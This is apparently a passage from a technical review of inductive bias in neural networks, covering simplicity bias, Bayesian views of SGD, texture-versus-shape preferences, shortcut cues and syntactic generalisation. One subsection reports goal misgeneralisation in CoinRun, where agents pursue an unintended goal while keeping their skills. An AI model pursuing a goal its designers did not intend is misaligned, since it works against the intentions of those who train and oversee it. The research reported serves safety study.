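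The researchers then used Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the trained functions without simulating any training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs therefore has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. The researchers multiplied the probability of fitting the examples by the prior for each level of complexity, and the resulting predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs per setting.

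For images, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Test error again rose with the spread of the weights, and random networks with a larger spread computed more complex functions. But the spread also determines where gradient descent starts, and a bad starting point can harm training even if the prior is unimportant. In the seven-input system, the successful Bayesian predictions make the prior the better explanation. The image systems were too large for the same calculation, so the evidence from them is weaker.

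### Architectures and tasks that favour complexity

The bias towards simple functions also depends on the components of the network. Teney and colleagues (2024) measured the frequencies in the outputs of random networks and concluded that the bias comes from components such as ReLU units and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, and is not built into neural networks in general. Changing the activation function (the non-linear function each unit applies) or the weights of the normalisation layers changed how complex the networks' functions tended to be. In later work they trained the activation functions as well, and found that different tasks benefit from different strengths of simplicity bias.

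In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) looked for the same effect in CLIP, a family of large models trained on images and their captions. They measured simplicity by dividing the model's sensitivity to coarse, low-frequency changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine, high-frequency ones. In a version of CLIP with ReLU units, smoothing the units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 after fine-tuning. An earlier measure, based on how much the output varies as one image blends into another, stayed at about 0.31.

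Models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources but were less resistant to adversarial attacks, which alter pixels slightly to cause a mistake. A bias that helps with one goal can therefore hinder another, even on the same kind of data. These are correlations across modified models, and smoothing the units may change more than the preferred complexity.

For transformers, the architecture of most language models, the main evidence uses a different measure of simplicity. A Boolean function's sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone, taken over all input combinations. Parity on seven inputs has a sensitivity of 7, the maximum, while a function that copies one input has a sensitivity of 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) found that random transformers compute low-sensitivity functions more often than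 random LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Trained transformers also computed functions of lower sensitivity than trained LSTMs. When the target function depended on only a few of the inputs, transformers generalised almost perfectly even with some wrong labels in the training data, whereas LSTMs overfitted.

### The chance of fitting the data at random

In Bayes' rule with noiseless labels, P(S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network gets every training label right. Valle Pérez and colleagues put it into a PAC-Bayes bound for n training examples:

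−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

Here ε is the average expected error of functions drawn from the posterior. The more easily random networks fit the data, the lower the bound.

For 10,000 images, P(S) is much too small to estimate by sampling. Researchers can approximate it because the outputs of an infinitely wide random network on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that this model, called a Gaussian process, closely matched the frequencies of an ordinary network's labels for ten MNIST images.

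The bounds for a convolutional network on two-class versions of three data sets were as follows.

| Data set | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

Random guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, so the CIFAR-10 bound is only just informative, and the bound of 51.8 per cent for a fully connected network is vacuous. The MNIST bound implies that about one random network in 10⁶²⁰ fits all 10,000 labels. Random guessing would fit them with a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹⁰, so the architecture's bias makes a perfect fit much more likely, but such networks are still far too rare to find by sampling.

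This bound is a theorem that relates error to one defined quantity, which researchers can at least approximate for large networks. However, it covers functions drawn from the posterior, so it applies to a trained network only if training selects functions with roughly their posterior probabilities, as Valle Pérez and colleagues assume.

### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones using 10,000 training images. They defined the network's function as the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions. Only 166,751 of these mislabel three or fewer of the images.

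Researchers trained a network a million times from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They also drew a million functions from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process. The average error was 1.88 per cent for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian-process draws.

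Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews and for several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that the parameter–function map is the main source of the bias and that the optimiser has a second-order effect.

Their explanation compares the volume of weight space in which the network computes a given function with the volume of starting points from which training reaches that function. If the first varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it. By this heuristic argument, the match should be weaker when the posterior is less concentrated. To test this, the researchers randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks.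 The average error was 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for the trained networks.

An older argument relies on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if the noise from random batches were constant and equally strong in all directions, training would resemble a random walk whose long-run distribution, at the right noise level, is the Bayesian posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses how training with a constant learning rate moves around an optimum, and how to set that rate so that the parameter values along the way approximate posterior samples. Neither result explains the MNIST match well, because the noise in real networks differs between directions, and Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as the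 network fitted all the labels, before it could reach a long-run distribution.

The match is less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of each function is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. If both methods tend to misclassify the same few digits, they will assign similar probabilities to whole functions. The match is still informative, but it is closer to 100 agreements than to 10³⁰, one for each possible function.

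The Gaussian process also replaces the actual network with an infinitely wide one. In the main experiment, which used squared error, its posterior favours functions whose outputs on the training images are close to the targets of +1 and −1. This is stricter than requiring every label to be correct, because an output of 0.01 also gives the correct label when the target is +1.

### Guess and check

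Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a method called "guess and check", which draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit every training label. It uses neither a Gaussian process nor gradient descent. They reported that, once they had adjusted the loss for the size of the weights, these networks generalised much like trained ones with a similar loss. They argued that good solutions occupy more of the weight space than bad ones.

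Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. One of their tasks was to tell the digit 0 from 7 after 16 training examples. They used each method to collect 2,000 small convolutional networks that fit the examples. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 82.8 per cent for guess and check and 83.6 per cent for stochastic gradient descent. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent.

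Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies all the examples correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny, so training almost stops while some examples are still close to the decision boundary. Smaller starting weights allow training to continue and increase the margin. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change any classification in a ReLU network without bias terms.

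Peleg and Hein also took networks they had found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and trained them further with gradient descent. This improved test accuracy in almost every case.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent. For guess and check, width made almost no difference to test accuracy or to the chance that a random network fitted the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Deeper networks were less accurate under guess and check, and no more accurate, sometimes less, under gradient descent. Random networks were also less likely to fit the data when they were deeper. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for very small training sets, since deeper networks often do better when data are plentiful.

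Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to the adjusted loss, which divides the network's output by the product of the layers' norms. That product also depends on the width, so equal adjusted losses do not mean equal margins in networks of different sizes. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the output's steepest slope, guess and check appeared to get worse with width at a given loss. Their conclusions are based on average test accuracy, which doesn't require this adjustment.

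### How long training remembers its starting weights

A bias in the starting weights can affect the trained network only if training preserves it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* examines this by varying the scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25 in ResNets, a type of deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent fitted over 99.5 per cent of the training labels at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest.

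The table shows the difference between the best and worst average accuracy across starting scales, for a nine-layer network and batches of 128.

| Training procedure | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
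| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of images) | 0.0 |

Longer training did not help. To explain this, the researchers define a clock, a running total over training steps, for each process that erases the influence of the starting scale. For plain stochastic gradient descent, each step adds the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. After 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, the total is about 0.0007 with the settings in the first row. It is about 4.7 with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, and the results then depend much less on the starting scale. The settings in the first row would need nearly two million epochs to reach 4.7. For weight decay, each step adds the learning rate times the decay coefficient, so the total usually grows much faster. These formulas come from simple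 linear models and fit the ResNet measurements only roughly.

The standard recipe also gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularising effects that build up during training, not from the parameter–function map at the start.

The experiment is strong evidence that the optimiser matters, but it cannot show that training erases the influence of the prior over functions, because it barely changed that prior. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals after each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant hardly changes the function. The prior should therefore have been almost the same at every starting scale, and the large differences in accuracy must have come mainly from how training proceeded.

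### The architecture's share and the optimiser's share

The results of Peleg and Hein support both sides, depending on how one measures the optimiser's contribution. On their two-digit task, where random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, guess and check reached 82.8 per cent without any optimiser. That is about 70 per cent of the gain over chance that gradient descent achieved. But gradient descent had an error rate of 3.7 per cent, almost four-fifths lower than the 17.2 per cent for guess and check.

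Mingard and colleagues similarly distinguish why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from how to make a working network better. The evidence for the parameter–function map as an answer to the first question is strong. Guess and check generalises far better than chance, which an account based only on gradient descent cannot explain. Weakening the preference for simple functions also makes trained networks worse in the way that Bayes' rule predicts.

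The optimiser's contribution may not always be small. Changing the starting scale while leaving the prior almost unchanged moved test accuracy by about 13 points in one study and 26 in the other. With 20 per cent random labels, trained networks made more than twice as many mistakes as the Gaussian process. Even in the MNIST experiments with clean labels, raising Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call this a second-order effect because it is tiny compared with the gap between a trained network and random guessing, but an engineer would consider it a large loss.

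It is still unclear why the Gaussian process matched gradient descent so closely on 10,000 clean images when guess and check did so much worse on 16. One likely reason is the amount of data. Mingard and colleagues found that the Gaussian process matched gradient descent more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The margin may be another reason. Guess and check accepts a network that barely classifies each example correctly, while the squared-error posterior favours outputs close to the targets, as continued training does. If this is right, part of what Mingard and colleagues attribute to the parameter–function map comes from the choice of loss. Running guess and check with a minimum margin could test this.

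### What small experiments can show

Experiments on small systems can refute general claims. Sampling a few thousand networks at random shows that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation, and one change in the starting weights shows that gradient descent can still make a large difference. For functions with seven inputs, researchers can also calculate the prior, the fit to the data and the posterior separately, which they cannot do for large networks.

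These experiments cannot establish how much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute in a large model. The computation needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of training examples, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 for their comparisons. Comparing function probabilities directly has a similar limit, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of networks one has to train. The studies that compared trained networks with random draws used mainly two-class tasks and no language models.

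The definition of a function in these comparisons is also narrow. In the MNIST experiment, two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels to 100 test digits, so they may still generalise differently.

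## Experiments with training data that fit two rules

To find out which rule a trained network follows, researchers need inputs on which the possible rules disagree. In one common experiment, they choose two rules, train a network on data that both rules fit equally well, and then test it where the rules give different answers, as the line and the cubic do for f(0) on the 0-to-18 problem.

When training data fit two rules, neither the training labels nor held-out examples from the same source favour one rule over the other. *Position* demonstrates this with small transformers trained on strings such as aabb and aaabbb. Every string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. Test prompts such as abaa already break the ordering rule, but a network can still balance the counts by adding bb. On average, the trained transformers balanced the counts for 43.7 per cent of the prompts, while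 untrained ones never did. The researchers also trained versions with an extra loss term that encouraged or discouraged balanced completions. All the versions reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they balanced the counts.

### Reliable cues and available cues

Two cues can predict the label equally reliably but differ in how easily a network can extract them from the input. Suppose colour and outline both identify an object, and a network classifies by colour. The network may have a general preference for colour, or these particular pictures may have contained large patches of colour and thin outlines, in which case the preference might disappear with other pictures.

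In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction "availability" and vary it separately from reliability. Each artificial example contains two hidden numbers, which serve as the cues. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, which sets the cue's reliability. They multiply each number by a chosen factor before mixing both into a 100-dimensional input. A larger factor makes a cue stronger in the input, and so more available, without making it more reliable. They then compare the network's reliance on each cue with that of the statistically best classifier.

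When both cues were 90 per cent reliable, networks favoured the stronger one. They also favoured a less reliable cue if it was amplified enough. A cue that was 85 per cent reliable but 64 times as strong as the other produced a bias, which was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an 18-layer ResNet relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also analysed the neural tangent kernel of very wide two-layer networks. Using several approximations, they derived the bias for ReLU units and showed that linear networks do not have it.

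Availability is harder to isolate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a misleading cue's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label, so high measured availability may partly reflect the cue's reliability. Researchers also have to know what the cues are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies used partly artificial data sets because features have no general definition.

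### Texture and shape

The cat with an elephant's skin comes from the best-known test of this kind. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined only object and texture images that all four of their networks had already classified correctly. People saw each combined picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

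The table shows how often people and networks answered by shape. The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, so nobody had ensured that shape and texture predicted the category equally well in the training data. Texture alone predicts it fairly well. A network that used only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, still had the correct category among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

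Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the objects. The patch network scored only 10.0 per cent on the repainted pictures. When an ordinary ResNet-50 was trained on them, 81 per cent of its answers to the conflict pictures matched the shape, compared with 22 per cent after normal training. Without further training, its top five guesses also included the correct category for 82.6 per cent of the original photographs. The architecture can learn either rule, so the texture preference depends heavily on the data.

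### What shifts the texture preference

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that milder changes to the data also reduce texture bias. Engineers usually train image networks on randomly cropped copies of each picture, which may contain as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. The researchers tried less severe crops, along with colour distortion, blur and noise. These are forms of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data.

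The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The first column of figures shows the percentage of shape answers among answers that matched either cue, and the other two columns show percentages of all answers.

| Training pictures | Shape preference | Matched shape | Matched texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% |
| Central crops | 28.4% | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% |
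| The same, with crops of at least 64 per cent | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| The same, with more frequent alterations and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% |

Augmentation raised the shape preference by about 43 percentage points but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Differences between architectures were smaller. With standard crops, the shape preference ranged from 11.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 28.2 per cent for AlexNet. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights parts of an image by their content and position, lowered the preference only from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent.

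The training objective had a moderate effect on shape preference, but part of that effect comes from how the score is calculated. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated had a shape preference of 32.3 per cent, against 21.9 per cent for a comparable classifier. It matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2 against 13.5 per cent), and its preference was higher mainly because it matched the texture less often (29.8 against 48.2 per cent). In the augmentation experiments, by contrast, the networks did become better at recognising shapes.

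Networks trained in the standard way also represented shape better than their answers suggested. A linear classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6 per cent. The later layers lost some of the shape information. Networks trained on conflict pictures labelled by shape learned the task easily. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that the texture preference comes mainly from ImageNet training, not from a general bias of convolutional networks.

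Some newer models prefer shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape preference of 87 per cent for its largest model. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99 per cent for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the preference also depends on how the question is worded. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024) reported that changing only the prompt moved the shape preference between 49 and 72 per cent.

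These models differ from ResNet-50 in size, training data, objective and architecture, so the scores do not show which difference mattered. Chang and colleagues measured the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity in CLIP, but this gives only indirect evidence about architecture. After fine-tuning, the ratio was 3.18 for a transformer version and 1.59 for a version based on ResNet-50. It was 0.57 for a larger ResNet, so the two ResNets differed by a larger factor than the transformer and the smaller ResNet did. Sensitivity to coarse changes also does not show which cue a model would follow if shape and texture conflicted.

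### Simple cues that beat reliable ones

With artificial data, researchers can make the cues equally reliable but vary their difficulty. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, rendered ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which two of these properties always went together, so either one predicted the label perfectly. They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the networks' upper layers.

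Both before and after training, colour was easier to read from the network's layers than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Sometimes the network lost information during training about a property that predicted the label perfectly. The order of shape and texture in these pictures is the opposite of the ImageNet result, although the two tests measure different things. Reading a property from a layer does not show that the network's answer depends on it.

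In their next experiment, each input had 32 bits, with an easy cue in the first half and a difficult one in the second. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue, but the difficult one required computing the parity of several bits, which needs at least one hidden layer. The difficult cue was always 90 per cent reliable. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples already relied more on the easy cue than on the difficult one when the easy cue was only 80 per cent reliable. A larger training set might have changed how much the network relied on each cue.

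Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger preference. They defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows. Their main data set had 50 coordinates, any one of which could separate the two classes perfectly. The first coordinate needed only one cut, while each of the others arranged the classes in five alternating bands and so needed four.

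To measure how much a network relied on a coordinate, the researchers shuffled that coordinate's values among the examples, which removed any information it carried about the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the other 49 together changed none of their classifications. The same networks learned the banded coordinates perfectly when the simple one was absent. Their reliance on the simple coordinate matches the preference for low frequencies, since a function that alternates more often has a higher frequency.

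The pattern also appeared in pictures that placed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks made no use of the photographs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, classified 95.4 per cent correctly when given only the photographs.

Simplicity bias can even raise the ordinary test error. In another version, the simple coordinate was 95 per cent reliable, while each of the others had seven bands and was perfectly reliable. Even after an extensive search over the settings of stochastic gradient descent, networks still relied only on the simple coordinate and classified about 95 per cent of the test examples correctly. They fitted between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples, so they must have memorised most of those for which the simple coordinate was misleading.

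Shah and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many noise coordinates. Gradient descent gave the linear coordinate far more weight and barely changed the weights on the banded one, even when the gap between the classes was much wider on the banded coordinate. A classifier that used both would have had a larger margin, so the finding that gradient descent with small steps maximizes the margin in linear models does not carry over here.

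The choice of optimiser can weaken the preference, as Adam did for the digits with a coloured patch. Shah and colleagues also chose cues that differed greatly in difficulty, and they conjecture that their findings extend to natural data.

### Word order and sentence structure

Language offers pairs of rules that differ in kind and not only in difficulty. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules disagree about a sentence such as

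Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle.

Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", which is correct English. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Linguists call the rule about the main clause hierarchical because it depends on how phrases are nested, and the rule about the first auxiliary linear because it depends only on word order.

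McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions that fit both rules. Sentences like the one about zebras appeared in training only with the instruction to repeat them unchanged. At test time, the first word of the network's question showed which rule it had used. In a second task, networks changed sentences from the past to the present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

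The researchers mainly tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update an internal state. Some had attention, which here lets the network use its state after each earlier word. The table gives the median percentage of hierarchical answers over 100 training runs.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) without attention | 1% | 4% |
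| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| Network built around the correct parse tree | 99% | 94% |

Small design choices had large effects on the question task. A GRU keeps all the values in its internal state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM leaves some of them unlimited. Adding such a limit to an LSTM with position-based attention raised the share of its answers that followed the hierarchical rule from 5 to 43 per cent. But no recurrent network that read the words in sequence preferred the hierarchical rule in the tense task, so success on the question task did not reflect a general preference for sentence structure.

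Only the network built around parse trees, which show how the words group into phrases, chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. When its trees instead simply grouped the words from right to left, it chose that rule in only 5 per cent of questions and 7 per cent of tense changes. McCoy and colleagues also trained a tree network and a sequential GRU on unambiguous examples of either question rule, and both networks always produced the correct first word. The difference between them is thus a preference bias, since both could learn either rule.

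### Longer training, other objectives and other sentences

These results suggested that human-like grammar might require built-in tree structure, and early experiments with transformers suggested the same. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute those failures largely to ending training too soon. Researchers had usually stopped when accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stopped improving. At that point, average accuracy on sentences for which the two rules give different answers was below 40 per cent for questions and below 50 per cent for tense. After 300,000 training steps, it had risen to almost 90 per cent for questions and almost 80 per cent for tense.

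The long delay resembles grokking in modular arithmetic, and Murty and colleagues call it structural grokking. They trained ten networks at each depth from two to ten layers. Most networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Networks were more likely to learn it when a tree-shaped calculation could closely approximate their internal processing. The size of the weights did not predict success, as the shallow networks had the largest weights and never generalised hierarchically.

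The training objective matters as well. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared several objectives on the same kinds of data. Transformers trained as language models, to predict every next word, consistently generalised hierarchically, while those trained only to produce the output sentence from the input often did not. Murty and colleagues also trained their transformers as language models, so the objective may partly explain their success.

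Predicting the input sentence gives a network extra practice with sentence structure, even though the example questions remain ambiguous. Ahuja and colleagues also found that a trained transformer can contain smaller networks that follow the hierarchical rule and others that follow the linear one. They uncovered these smaller networks by removing selected parts of the transformer.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the mixture of training sentences. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule from grammatically complex sentences with embedded clauses and the linear rule from simpler sentences. With a mixture of both, the result differed between training runs. Some networks settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two during training.

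Training on a related task can also provide the missing evidence. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on the ambiguous tense task together with an unambiguous version of the question task. When both tasks used auxiliary verbs such as "does", the network's share of hierarchical answers in the tense task rose from 4 to 99 per cent. The question data happened to contain examples of a verb agreeing with a distant subject, which is what the tense task tests, so the researchers do not interpret the rise as the transfer of an abstract principle.

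### Inputs that training never covers

In some cases a theorem identifies the rule. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. Part of the input space never appears in training. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but every training example has x₁ = 1. The rules x₂ and x₁x₂ then fit equally well, and so does any mixture

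f(x₁, x₂) = c·x₂ + (1 − c)·x₁x₂.

When x₁ = −1, the two rules give opposite answers for every value of x₂.

The researchers define the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data with the least weight on the highest-degree products of inputs, with ties broken by the weight on products of the next degree down, and so on. Here that function has c = 1, so it returns x₂. If the target is x₁x₂, it has no training error but is wrong for every input with x₁ = −1.

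Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved that some simple models approach the minimum-degree interpolator, including certain models with fixed random features. Their transformers did much the same in experiments. The kernel calculation from earlier helps explain why. If a kernel gives x₂ an eigenvalue of 1 and x₁x₂ an eigenvalue of 0.01, measured over all four inputs, then the function it learns minimises

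c²/1 + (1 − c)²/0.01.

The solution is c = 0.99. For x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is 0.98, close to the 1 that the rule x₂ gives and far from the −1 that the rule x₁x₂ gives.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that higher-degree products kept some weight with larger learning rates and in some networks that learn features. The minimum-degree rule is therefore an approximation for those networks. Degree is another specific measure of simplicity. It always ranks the lower-degree rule as simpler, though a person would probably not consider x₁x₂ much more complicated than x₂. The researchers use the minimum-degree rule to explain why networks trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones, since the additional positions never vary in training.

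### Agents that learn another goal

Agents that learn by trial and error face the same ambiguity when two goals lead to the same rewards. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level.

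The researchers then placed the coin at random positions. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that was merely confused would instead crash into obstacles or stop moving.

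Moving right may have been the more available rule, because it was useful throughout the level. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem, which suggests they had learned to follow colour instead of shape.

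"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent may not represent an aim internally. The experiment has become an important example in AI safety because training performance does not reveal the failure. Language models can also generalise in ways their trainers did not intend. For example, fine-tuning on one narrow task can change their answers to unrelated questions.

### The same training, different rules

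Training runs with the same data, architecture and settings can produce networks that follow different rules. Usually the runs differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. In the question task, simple recurrent networks with content-based attention gave a median of 64 per cent hierarchical answers, but individual runs ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. A researcher who trained only one of these networks could have concluded that the architecture strongly preferred one rule or the other, depending on the run.

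Larger networks vary in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary held-out examples was always between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also tested pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer", but a model that checks only for shared words would accept the inference. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

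Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that such differences can correspond to separate regions of weight space. They measured test loss along the straight line between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned networks. Within some groups of networks the loss stayed low along the whole line, but between groups it rose sharply. The groups also followed different rules on specially designed test sentences. One group mostly ignored word order, and another relied on simple syntactic patterns.

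The amount of variation depends on the task. Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of separately trained networks by recording which pictures each treated as similar. The correlation between these patterns was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shapes and 0.41 for networks trained on the more difficult texture task. In their experiments with bit strings, an easy cue also produced more consistent internal representations than a difficult one. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, training was most consistent when the data clearly favoured one rule.

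An average over runs can therefore be misleading. If half the networks always follow one rule and half always follow the other, the average rate for each rule is 50 per cent, but no individual network follows either rule half the time. In such cases, the best description of a training procedure's inductive bias is the probability that it produces a network following each rule. This is harder to test than a fixed preference, because researchers need many training runs and test examples on which the rules give different answers.

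### Which preferences lasted

The most consistent finding is that networks favour cues that are easy to extract, even when harder ones are more reliable. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for bit strings as well as pictures. But researchers measured ease in different ways, using the strength of a cue, the number of pieces in a decision boundary, or how well a linear classifier could read the cue from an untrained network. The last measure is the most useful for prediction because it doesn't require training the main network. It ranked colour, shape and texture correctly in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, but someone still has to think of the cues to compare.

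More specific preferences often reversed when the training changed, so they are not fixed properties of an architecture. Convolutional networks preferred texture after standard ImageNet training but not after training on repainted pictures. Transformers switched from linear to hierarchical rules when trained for longer, and their choice also depended on the training objective and the mix of sentences. CoinRun agents changed their behaviour when the coin's position varied during training.

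The grammar reversals are more informative about inductive bias than the ImageNet and coin reversals. Repainting ImageNet or moving the coin makes one of the two rules inconsistent with the training data. These experiments show that data can override a preference, but they do not show that the preference itself has changed. In the grammar experiments, the question examples still fitted both rules, but the choice between them changed when the researchers changed the objective, the training time or the other sentences. A network's preference between two rules can therefore depend on parts of the training that do not directly test either of them.

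## Generalisation in large pretrained models

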